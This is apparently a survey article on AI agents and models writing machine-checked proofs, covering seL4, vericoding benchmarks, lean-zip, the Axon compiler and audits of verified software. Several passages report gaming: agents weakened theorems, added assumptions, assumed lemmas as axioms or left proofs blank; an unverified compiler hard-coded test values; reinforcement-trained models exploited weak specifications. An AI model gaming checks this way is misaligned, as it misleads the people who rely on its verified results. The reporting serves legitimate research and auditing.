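seL4 is a harder case for general models, because its proofs rely on tactics and lemmas that appear nowhere else. Two groups trained small models on seL4's existing proofs in Isabelle. A company could run models of this size on its own computers without sending confidential code to an AI provider.

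In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a seven-billion-parameter model with many hand-built tools. In each round of the search, the model suggests 128 next steps for each of up to five unfinished proofs. Fixed rules try to repair steps that Isabelle rejects. Other tools look for counterexamples and duplicates, so that the search can skip false goals and goals it has already seen. For one theorem about the overflow of signed numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicates, and 52.3% of the rest led to goals with a counterexample. If the search fails, Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the most promising proofs.

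This system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The system still proved 69.8% of the test theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data. He and his colleagues also checked for memorised proofs by measuring how closely the system's proofs resembled the human ones. The resemblance was low and decreased as the proofs got longer, whereas memorised proofs should have stayed similar at any length.

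The 77.6% figure overstates the labour saved, because many seL4 theorems have very short proofs. The system proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the test. Since the effort to verify seL4 grew in proportion to lines of proof, 36.2% is a better guide than 77.6% to how much of the work such a system could do unaided.

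Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained another model of the same size on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of its purpose. Their model, AutoReal-Prover, writes a complete proof without consulting Isabelle along the way. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from parts of the seL4 proof that the project lists as important. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an earlier best result of 27.06%, which a system called Selene achieved with GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. When He and colleagues ran Selene with GPT-4o on their own test theorems, it proved 5.6%. Results differ so much between sets of theorems that these scores can't be used to tell which of the two new systems is better.

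They also don't show that seL4 proofs need a specially trained model. He and his colleagues gave one example theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both misused a tactic specific to program verification and cited lemmas that don't exist, and they still failed after several rounds of corrections. But one theorem is a weak test, and an agent like Aria's could have searched the files for the right lemmas. Running such an agent on all the test theorems would be a fairer comparison.

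### When the model must also write the code or the specification

In the tests described so far, the model receives a theorem and has to prove it. Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, require more. In vericoding, the model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports results for both kinds of task. On DafnyBench, where the program already exists and the model only restores missing annotations, the best model solved 89.2% of 782 tasks, and 96.8% were solved by at least one model. On FVAPPS, a set of 4,006 programming problems in Lean, models had to write the program too. GPT-5 solved 38.0%, and the next best model solved 12.7%. The language also made a large difference. On 157 problems posed in both languages, GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny but only 30.7% in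 Verus, a verifier for Rust. These scores date from September 2025, and more recent models would probably do better.

CLEVER goes further by starting from an English description. For each of its 161 small problems, a model must write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the reference. When CLEVER was published in 2025, the best systems completed all four steps for only one problem.

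*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an audit first released as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, repeated the test with three general coding agents. The best result was 59 of 161. The original test allowed 600 seconds and the newer agents had different time limits, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark rather than difficulty with proving. The agents argued that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed every case and agreed. On problems where the specification and everything else supplied were sound, the three agents completed between 75.2% and 96.2%, although the benchmark had looked almost impossible a year earlier.

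Even correct references caused trouble, because an English description can have more than one reasonable formal reading. Checking whether two specifications are equivalent doesn't show which one the customer wanted. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write down all the acceptable readings of 105 problems. It produced 290 candidate specifications, only 15 of which were equivalent to the reference. Some of the others failed because the reference was wrong, and some were defensible interpretations that the benchmark rejected.

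VERINA and VeriBench also test specifications. Like CLEVER, VERINA starts from English and asks for a specification, a program and a proof, but it mostly uses tests rather than a formal proof to compare the specification with its reference. In trials restricted to proofs, Sosso and colleagues found that agents based on Claude Code did best on the sound parts of CLEVER and VERINA. VeriBench gives the model a Python program to turn into Lean.

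One way to avoid writing a specification is to use an existing program instead. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it always gives the same results as the old one. They succeeded with single functions and within applications, sometimes by replacing the algorithm. The proof does not show that the old program was right, so any bugs in its results carry over to the new one.

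### From single functions to whole repositories

Small problems have become too easy to show which systems are better. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) described VerusBench, a test of isolated functions, as close to saturation. Real software consists of many files whose definitions and proofs depend on one another. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes 500 theorems from such projects in Lean and keeps the surrounding files. Provers had only modest success, and did worse the more layers of definitions a theorem depended on. They did better when the relevant definitions were picked out for them, but still failed to prove many of the theorems.

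*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a software team would need. It converts 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent receives the specifications and must write all the code and proofs. In a small banking example, one specification requires that creating a new account gives it a balance of zero. Other specifications constrain the same functions, so the agent can't treat each one separately. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, since the code could have a bug that violates an unproved one.

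The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. All four combinations of model and agent failed on the same ten projects, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. On the hardest projects, the best agent didn't prove any of the specifications.

The agents mostly failed on properties that involve several parts of a project. They tried to prove each specification by itself instead of first building a library of lemmas that many proofs could share. Because the agents were free to write the code, they sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. But in harder projects, their changes to one file often broke proofs in another.

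This helps explain how one general agent could prove everything in Iris while others failed on more than a third of Vero, though the comparison is loose because the models and subject matter were different. Experts had already arranged Iris's thousands of lemmas so that each followed from earlier ones without too much difficulty. Vero's agents had to create such an arrangement themselves, and they did not manage it on the harder projects.

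### General and hand-built methods compared

General agents now match or beat many provers with a hand-built strategy, as Sutton's argument predicts. Aria's results on reglang don't isolate the effect of its method, however, because Aria also used a much newer model than Rango. In studies by Tu and colleagues and Kozyrev and colleagues that kept the model the same, the design that people had put more work into did better. Requena and colleagues used a stronger model and found that a simple design could nearly match an elaborate one. These findings are compatible if hand-built strategies mainly make up for weaknesses in the model, and so become less useful as models improve. Testing that explanation would require running a current model in both kinds of system on the same theorems, which none of these studies did.

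The successful general agents also rely on another kind of human engineering, in the checks that stop an agent from deleting a lemma and the error reports that show it where a proof went wrong. This work does not encode anyone's ideas about how to prove a particular theorem, and much of it carries over from one project to the next. Aria, for example, used the same harness design for Rocq and Lean.

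Choosing the lemmas for a large proof takes knowledge of the particular system. Experts chose them for Iris and seL4, and the results on Vero suggest that this step is now harder to automate than proving lemmas somebody has already stated.

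## Reports from people who built verified software with AI agents

In most benchmarks, an agent gets a theorem or a list of specifications and works alone until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. People who build software with agents can step in when the agent is stuck, change the design, or decide that a theorem was the wrong one to prove. Their reports are less precise than experiments, but they cover whole projects, including the work of choosing definitions and lemmas, which Vero's agents found hard.

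### The rewrite of zlib in Lean

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit Lean FRO, which develops Lean, gave Claude the job of converting the C library zlib, mentioned earlier, to Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, described the result, lean-zip, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude had no special training for proofs and no specially built tools. It first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, including DEFLATE, the method at its core. This version passed zlib's existing tests, and the theorems came next. When de Moura wrote, a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one were still in progress.

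The main theorem is a round trip:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

It holds for every sequence of bytes shorter than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and at every compression level, a setting that trades speed for smaller output. The "ok" means that the decompressor returns a result rather than an error. For any such input, the decompressor therefore recovers the exact original bytes from this compressor's output.

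The size limit comes from the proof's use of "fuel", not from compression itself. Fuel is a cap on the number of steps a function may take, and it is a common way to prove in Lean that a function stops. Claude picked a limit that was enough to complete the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a version of the theorem that the Lean project presented in June, the caller sets the largest output the decompressor may produce, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

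De Moura gives no time or cost and says only that Claude needed minimal human guidance. He describes one agent, while *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports ten.

### What the round trip leaves open

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the round-trip theorem. They would also satisfy the two other theorems De Moura mentions, which cover round trips for raw DEFLATE data and for the related gzip format. According to To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, the proofs also cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum for detecting damaged data. Theorems about these parts could rule out such functions if they show that the code follows the published DEFLATE standard. Neither account says whether they do, so the best evidence in either that lean-zip uses the right format is that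 it passed zlib's tests.

Eight years before lean-zip, Senjak (2018) wrote and tested a formal version of the DEFLATE standard in Coq and proved that a compressor and decompressor are inverses of each other. The lean-zip theorem is of the same kind, but a general-purpose model wrote its proof, which was new.

The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself. A decompressor in normal use mostly receives files from other programs, which may have compressed the same data differently, and some of those files will be damaged or malicious. lean-zip's ZIP archive parser has no theorems, and a later search for bugs found a defect in it.

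The proof covers only the new Lean code, so programs that include the C library don't benefit from it. zlib's website, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists memory errors that the developers have recently fixed. One of these errors could cause writes up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer, and Claude Opus 5.5 found another. People who install lean-zip may also be running C. The README of kim-em's *lean-zip* describes the package as Lean bindings for zlib, which let Lean programs call the C library, and the verified code is an alternative in the same package.

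### A theorem about decoding tables

lean-zip inspired a software engineer who was learning Lean to write a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a theorem from this project that do-nothing code could not satisfy, because it is about a table the decoder uses and not about a round trip.

The table consists of numbered states. Each state has a symbol, a number of bits to read next, and a number to add to those bits, and the sum is the next state. Common symbols have more states. The theorem has four parts:

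- the table has the right number of states;
- each symbol has as many states as its probability requires;
- the sum is always a valid state;
- for any symbol that occurs, and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

In the blog's example, the table has 16 states, five of which belong to the symbol B. Those five lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, so together they reach every state exactly once. A fast decoder relies on this without checking it, and in most languages the programmer could only mention it in a comment.

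Several language models proved the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20-a-month subscription. They had to rewrite the code that builds the table because the engineer had used an imperative style that is harder to prove things about. The engineer has not published the decompressor, which is ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program. The engineer also had a more ambitious plan to replace Lean functions with fast machine code and prove the two equivalent, but neither the engineer nor the models could make this work for anything except tiny functions.

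### Compilers and a borrow checker

Larger projects have taken about a month. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that Claude Code, running Opus 4.6 and 4.7, wrote and verified in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Axon has 38,188 lines of Lean, of which 30,997 are theorems and proofs. Rinard did not read the verified code or the proofs. Axon translates a small language inspired by Fortran, without procedures or multidimensional arrays, into ARM assembly code, so it does much less than CompCert, which took 4 person-years.

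Like a compression library, a compiler could meet a weak specification by doing nothing useful. Axon's theorems guarantee that a compiled program can only halt, stop with one of two kinds of error, or run forever, and that the source program could have done the same. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy them. Rinard therefore added a theorem that the compiler always produces output for a well-formed program.

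For comparison, de Moura mentions an unverified C compiler of 100,000 lines, which Anthropic had parallel agents write in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but de Moura says it also contains values hard-coded only to pass the tests.

The other month-long project was about Move, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Move's borrow checker rejects programs that might follow a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents a new borrow checker, which co-author Ilya Sergey modeled in Lean using Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a program and some further conditions hold, running the program never causes the errors the checker should prevent. The theorem is about the Lean model, not the code that runs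 on the blockchain. The work took 27 working days and produced about 39,000 lines, including tests. At the seL4 project's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year, that would have taken one person over two and a half years, though agents may write longer proofs than necessary.

Agents needed less guidance on a smaller language. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (De Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built Radix, a small language inside Lean, in one weekend. Radix has about 7,400 lines, 52 theorems and five verified optimisations. De Moura wrote none of the code, but he told agents which documentation to read when they got stuck.

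Some people leave out the compiler. In *evm-smith*, an AI wrote 86 bytes of machine-level code for a contract on the Ethereum blockchain and a complete Lean proof that the contract stays solvent, so people only have to read the theorems.

### Where the agents went wrong

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) gives a frank account of failure. Its author had co-written a 2009 paper on a logic for multithreaded programs, and used Claude Code to turn it into Lean. The author acted as a "project manager" who had the agent write a plan, then told it to start each stage, and wrote almost no Lean by hand. This produced 2,535 lines, about half of what the plan called for.

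The agent occasionally completed a large task on the first attempt, but it usually needed one or more corrections. Fairly often it kept retrying the same failed fix, especially after a change to a definition that much of the code depended on. In the most damaging mistakes, which were rare, the agent misunderstood a concept in a way that Lean did not reject, recorded the misunderstanding in comments, and later relied on those comments. Finding and undoing these mistakes took so long that the author thinks the project was probably slower than doing it by hand.

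Agents also spent a long time trying to prove false statements. In the Move project, Claude tried to show that writing through one reference cannot invalidate another, but relied on a claim that is false for references created independently. Sergey found a different argument, based on the old and new values having the same type. Rinard saw the same problem in Axon, and often solved it by adding a check elsewhere in the compiler that made the theorem easy to prove. Spiwack had a better experience with the small SAT solver he built in Rocq for his September 2026 assessment. When his agent decided that something could not be proved, it produced counterexamples, which helped him find his mistakes.

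Agents sometimes changed the task to make it easier. Rinard reports that when a proof was difficult, Claude weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof blank and argued that this was acceptable. Spiwack's agent changed his specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. It once duplicated his whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. Aria's harness blocked many such tricks automatically, but Spiwack had to notice them himself. Changed statements are easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof, so he advises keeping the important ones separate, with very short proofs, to make any change stand out.

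### The work left to people

The main projects compare as follows. The projects whose reports name a model all used Claude, and all but one used Lean, so the reports are weak evidence about other models and proof assistants.

| Project | Size | Time | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic for threads (Galois) | 2,535 lines, half the plan | not stated | directed each stage, found conceptual errors |
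| lean-zip | not stated | not stated | "minimal" guidance |
| Radix (de Moura) | 7,400 lines | one weekend | gave occasional advice |
| Axon (Rinard) | 38,188 lines | 34 days | chose the design and theorems, redirected stuck proofs |
| Move borrow checker (Nowacki and colleagues) | 39,000 lines | 27 working days | encoded the typing rules, split up proofs, judged invariants |
| Zstandard tables (ImperialViolet) | not stated | 20 minutes for the main theorem | wrote the original code |
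| SAT solver (Spiwack) | over 7,000 lines in one proof file | not stated | wrote the specifications, monitored the agent |

People were most useful in choosing definitions. Move has data types with several variants, each with its own fields. When a program changes the variant, a reference to an old field may no longer point to anything. This broke a lemma that the whole proof needed. Claude suggested a representation that did not fix the problem. The human solution was to give every value the fields of all its variants and fill the unused ones with default values. The lemma then held without special cases.

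Splitting proofs into lemmas was also largely human work. Sergey rarely wrote any proof himself, but he kept making Claude break its proofs into named lemmas that it could prove separately, including 20 for one theorem about merging two branches of a program. Claude did more of the work on invariants. The proof needed 35, and Claude proposed most of them after a proof attempt had failed. Sergey decided whether to keep, reword or reject each one. The seL4 team spent more than half of its proof effort on invariants, so having an AI propose them could save a lot of labour, even if a person still makes the final choice.

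People also had to judge whether the definitions and theorems meant what they were supposed to mean, and some did so much more thoroughly than others. Nowacki and colleagues ran their Lean checker on 156 programs from the Move compiler's tests to confirm that it accepted and rejected the same ones as the compiler. They ran 31 programs to compare the outcomes with those in real Move, and used the same 31 to check that the theorem's 23 extra conditions can all be true at once, since otherwise the theorem would apply to nothing. Failed proofs exposed three mistakes in the rules. One was an unnecessarily strict check in the design itself, which the Move team confirmed and fixed.

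Rinard only scanned the parts of Axon that the proof takes for granted, which include about 200 lines that define the source language and 500 that model the processor. They looked plausible to him, but a proof can't catch an error in them. For example, the processor model leaves out the macOS rule that reserves one of the registers. Axon used that register, and a test revealed the mistake. The model also rounds twice when a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one instruction, while the real processor rounds once, so Axon's proof is not strictly accurate for programs that use this instruction.

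Galois has the same problem with its logic for threads. More than half of the Lean code is definitions, and the author would need to audit all of them to be sure the theorems match the 2009 paper. Spiwack had trouble writing specifications. The main invariant of his SAT solver took about 50 lines, and he left parts out, so the agent spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed. Each correction meant another round of proof attempts.

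### Repairing proofs after a change

In several of these reports, updating old proofs is among the things agents do best. Sergey added lists to the Move model in one day, although this changed more than 30 files, because Claude could make the same small change in each place. Adding types with several variants took five days. Spiwack also found agents good at repairing proofs after he changed the program, partly because they add missing lemmas in other files without being asked. He mentions a larger example by Nik Swami, who ported a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory, from one version of F* to another. The port still took a lot of work, but considerably less than it would have by hand.

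These results support Donaldson's expectation that models will make proofs easier to maintain, but they cover only a short period. The seL4 team has maintained its proof since 2009, whereas most of the projects here were a few weeks old when their developers described them.

Rinard reduced the need for repairs by verifying a checker rather than Axon's optimisations, which change often. Each optimisation produces a certificate, a set of claims about why the new program is equivalent to the old one. The checker tests the certificate, and if the check fails, the compiler discards the optimisation and continues with the old program. The checker has about 1,000 lines and its proof over 4,500. With this design, Claude could install a new way of assigning registers within minutes, without changing any proofs. The new method made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. Proofs for the rest of Axon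 took so long that they fell behind new features, and the compiler was unverified for most of its development.

Spiwack worries that people will stop understanding their own proofs. He no longer knew what was in his 7,000-line file, so when a proof took a long time he couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised. A person who writes proofs by hand notices a bad design because it is painful to work with, whereas an agent just uses more tokens.

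### Estimates of time and money

Nobody in these reports did the same project both with and without an agent, so every claim about time saved is based on an estimate. Lean estimates that the Move work would have taken five to six months without AI, while Sergey and his co-authors estimate a person-year. The Galois author thought that the agent had made the work slower. Models had improved between the two projects, but the projects also had different subjects, and either estimate could be wrong. Galois mentions a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

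Spiwack's comparison is the most useful for someone deciding whether to verify a program. Building his verified SAT solver with agents took much less time than writing the program and its proof by hand would have, but probably more than writing the program alone. If that is typical, agents will help teams that already want proofs, but give others little reason to start. By his estimate, the proofs used about a hundred times as much computing as the code, and he usually spent his weekly allowance of tokens in less than two days. A cheaper model gave disastrous results. He concluded that proofs are getting noticeably cheaper, though not necessarily cheap, which falls short of Kleppmann's prediction that they would become vastly cheaper.

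The published cases probably make agents look better than they are, because people write more often about projects that worked. Unfinished projects are sometimes documented too. At one point, the *VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard*, which tracks agents building a verified JavaScript compiler, listed the proofs for every main stage of the compiler as still to be done. De Moura's reports need particular caution because he leads the development of Lean and argues that the platform, not AI capability, is now the obstacle to verified software.

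### Experts and learners

Most people who supervised these projects had years of experience with formal methods. Spiwack wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. Rinard designed Axon around a research technique and gave Claude a sketch of the certificates and a reference to the original paper. The Galois author had learned Lean only that year but considered experience with theorem proving "absolutely necessary" for finding the agent's conceptual mistakes.

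There is less evidence about learners. Donaldson was new to Lean when he worked on his proof with AI, but he is a formal methods researcher. The intern who built CNnotator, Galois' tool for annotating C code with a language model, worked at a company that specialises in formal methods. The engineer behind ImperialViolet is the closest to an ordinary programmer, but has a long-standing interest in proof assistants and had once spent entire days proving simple things. The engineer could state the four properties of the decoding table because they follow from how the format works, and left the proof to the models. This result is the most encouraging for non-specialists, but it concerns one small component. None of these reports describes a person without such a background completing a large verified system.

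## Audits of verified software and machine-written proofs

The people who built these systems mostly judged their own success. Other researchers have looked for faults in verified software after a checker had accepted the proofs, and found them in the unverified code around the proofs, in specifications that required too little, and in the checking tools. When people train a model on a checker's verdicts, the tasks they set can also be faulty. Two audits from before language models provide a baseline, because people wrote all the proofs.

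### How the auditors searched

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing 11 C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. The researchers used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one executable's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

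This only works if a program has exactly one right output, and many C programs don't. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program may do anything. In another 52 cases, each compiler may choose between several behaviours. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The systems' developers had verified IronFleet in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar in Rocq. The auditors read the code and specifications, and tested the systems while randomly disturbing the network and file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They searched for more than eight months, including for mistakes in the protocols,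 the rules by which the servers coordinate.

Claude, an AI agent, did most of the work in the audit of lean-zip, the compression library that agents had written and verified in Lean. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, so Claude didn't know that the code had proofs. Knowing this might have led it to give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million runs, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

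### Faults in code the proofs did not cover

Yang and colleagues reported 79 bugs in GCC, 202 in LLVM (which includes Clang) and over 325 across all the compilers they tested. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also produced wrong code at first. The six bugs responsible were all in its unverified front end, the part that reads the C program. In one case, the source program compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1, and the compiled program treated −1 as the larger. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

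Many of the bugs in the other compilers were in the middle end, which optimises the program, including 49 in GCC and 75 in LLVM. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle end. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors.

The bug totals exaggerate the difference, because most of the testing was done on GCC and LLVM. The location of the bugs is better evidence. Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to test the middle end, and it found no bugs in the only middle end with a correctness proof. However, Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the audit provides no evidence about those features.

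The distributed systems show the same pattern. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, 11 of them in what they call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. Verdi's code, for example, treated the result of one network read as a client's whole request, and threw an exception when only part of it had arrived.

One of Chapar's bugs broke the property its developers had proved. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who can see the reply to a message can also see the message. The proof assumed a network that delivers every update exactly once, but the code used one that can lose or duplicate them. When an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, and a reader would then see the reply without the message. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network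 behaves as their model requires, but the people running Chapar use a network that can lose or duplicate updates.

The auditors found no mistakes in the protocols of any of the three systems. They also found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts. When they reviewed known bugs in four mature unverified systems, they found many protocol mistakes. This comparison somewhat favours the verified systems, which were research prototypes, because the unverified ones were mostly much larger and had many users to report bugs.

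Claude found two faults in lean-zip, neither of them in verified code. One was in the archive parser, about which nothing had been proved. The parser accepts whatever size a file lists for its contents. If that size is too large, the parser tries to reserve more memory than the machine has and crashes. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime adds a small fixed amount to the requested size. If the request is enormous, the sum overflows, as in Bloch's binary search, and wraps round to a small number. The runtime then reserves too little memory, and the program writes past the end of it. Every version of Lean up to that time had this bug.

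Neither fault contradicts the lean-zip theorem, which is about the compression and decompression functions as mathematical objects. The verified code's lack of memory errors is impressive, but it is largely due to the Lean language. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, also attributed it to Lean's type system. Ordinary programs in a memory-safe language would avoid many of the same errors without any proof that decompression restores the original file.

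The faults in the three audits were in these places:

| Audit | Verified code | Unverified code around it | Specification | Checking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 6 | 2, from one omission | not examined |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | not examined | not examined |

The CompCert row leaves out a handful of crashes, for which Yang and colleagues give no location.

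### Specifications that required too little

The two specification bugs in CompCert came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor. One part of an instruction holds only 16 bits, but the description left out this limit, so the proof allowed CompCert to put larger numbers there. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such numbers, as the developers had assumed it would.

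IronFleet's specification didn't require that a repeated request take effect only once. A client that gets no answer may resend its request, and if the request is to add one to a counter, the counter should still go up only once. IronFleet's code handled repeats correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, Dafny still accepted the program.

IronFleet's developers already knew about this and did not consider it a bug. They had proved linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single server, and they did not think this required ignoring repeats. They added a comment to say so. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most people who build on such a system would expect repeats to have no effect, and that the disagreement could lead to bugs.

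In the other case, a sample program for Chapar was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post about a new photo can also see the photo. It mistakenly checked the post again, so the check could never fail.

### Models that learn to exploit weak specifications

A person who notices a gap like these will probably report or ignore it, but training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its answer, which pushes the model towards any gap that makes acceptance easier. Tan (2026) calls the result specification hacking in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

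Tan trained a small open model to write verified Dafny programs by reinforcement learning. The 618 training tasks came from the vericoding benchmark described earlier, each with an English description and a formal specification. An answer earned 1 point if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled without verifying. An answer that changed the specification or switched off the verifier earned nothing.

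On 265 tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, the final average means that Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the answers. Taken by itself, this result suggests that the model had learned to program in Dafny.

Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks at successive stages of training. The answers had become short and repetitive. One task described a packing problem, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passed verification. Another asked for the area of a farm left after some land is taken away. Its specification contained a function that calculates this area, so the model could call it.

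Tan counts both programs as hacking, but the farm program gives the right answer and would satisfy a customer, even though the model learns little from calling a function somebody else wrote. The packing program is wrong, and checking its proof more carefully would not reveal this.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how common such specifications are. Tan later had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on difficulty, how well the specification matched the English, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed this filter, including 196 of the 677 in the group used for the first experiment. These figures don't measure how many tasks a model could exploit, because the filter also removed tasks that were just too easy, and a model supplied the ratings. But both these figures and the discovery that half of CLEVER's reference specifications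 were wrong are reasons to read scores on this benchmark with caution.

When Tan trained the model on the filtered tasks, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Some of the difference from the first experiment must be due to harder tasks. In a later version, the model received Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts, and the share of programs that verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Training on a checker's results can therefore teach a model something useful, though Tan had to discard about half the tasks first.

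### Wrong proofs that checkers accepted

The faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in checking tools in 2017 were mundane, and none was in the core of a verifier, the part that does the reasoning. IronFleet's build program checked only the first message in Dafny's report. If the solver crashed, a second message reported the crash, but the build program had already recorded a success. After a solver crash, it would therefore accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. Another tool reported no errors when a user interrupted it.

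By 2026, people were finding bugs in the kernel, the core software that checks proofs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

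The bug concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could also have been used to "prove" the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that the disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did not contain the same bug, but Lean's notes on the fix (2026) explain that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in the official kernel and the second checker, and that Kumar had shown this with a nanoda bug that has since been fixed.

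Kumar's bug was one of several such bugs that summer. A week before that bug was fixed, Lean (2026) repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Hulin's bug was less serious than Kumar's because only a malicious program of this kind could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

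The three faults that OpenAI reported later, mentioned earlier, were more varied. In its notes of 14 September, Lean (2026) describes all of them as routes to a contradiction:

- The kernel stored its answers about which expressions are equal in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions.
- One test answered "no" when it should have rejected the input. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
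- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free.

The last of these was in the same layer as the overflow that Claude found while testing lean-zip. A fault in the runtime can therefore undermine the checker as well as the programs it checks. Lean also began to reject older versions of GMP, the library it uses for large numbers, because their bugs could in rare cases lead it to accept wrong proofs.

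Lean can also accept an invalid proof when its kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a "proof" that fits in one screenshot, whereas Anthropic's full formalisation runs to 13 million lines. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or, faster, by compiling and running it. For certain extreme inputs, a function that extracts part of a text gave an empty result by the first method and the whole text by the second. Combining the two results yields a contradiction. Trail of Bits, a security review company, found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review.

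Machine Logic says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean, and that more could appear at any time. Lean may simply be getting more attention now that so many people and models use it.

### Remedies and their limits

Running several kernels can guard against a bug in any one of them. The Lean project hosts a website where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. This works better the more the kernels differ. The project describes lean4lean as not really independent, because its developers derived it from the official C++ kernel and it probably shares some of the bugs. Even so, lean4lean is believed to be free of the September bug that also affected nanoda, so it could have caught the bug when the other two checkers missed it.

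Two independent checkers are very unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. They offer less protection against somebody who designs a proof to fool both, as Kumar did. This is harder than fooling one checker because the attacker needs a bug in each.

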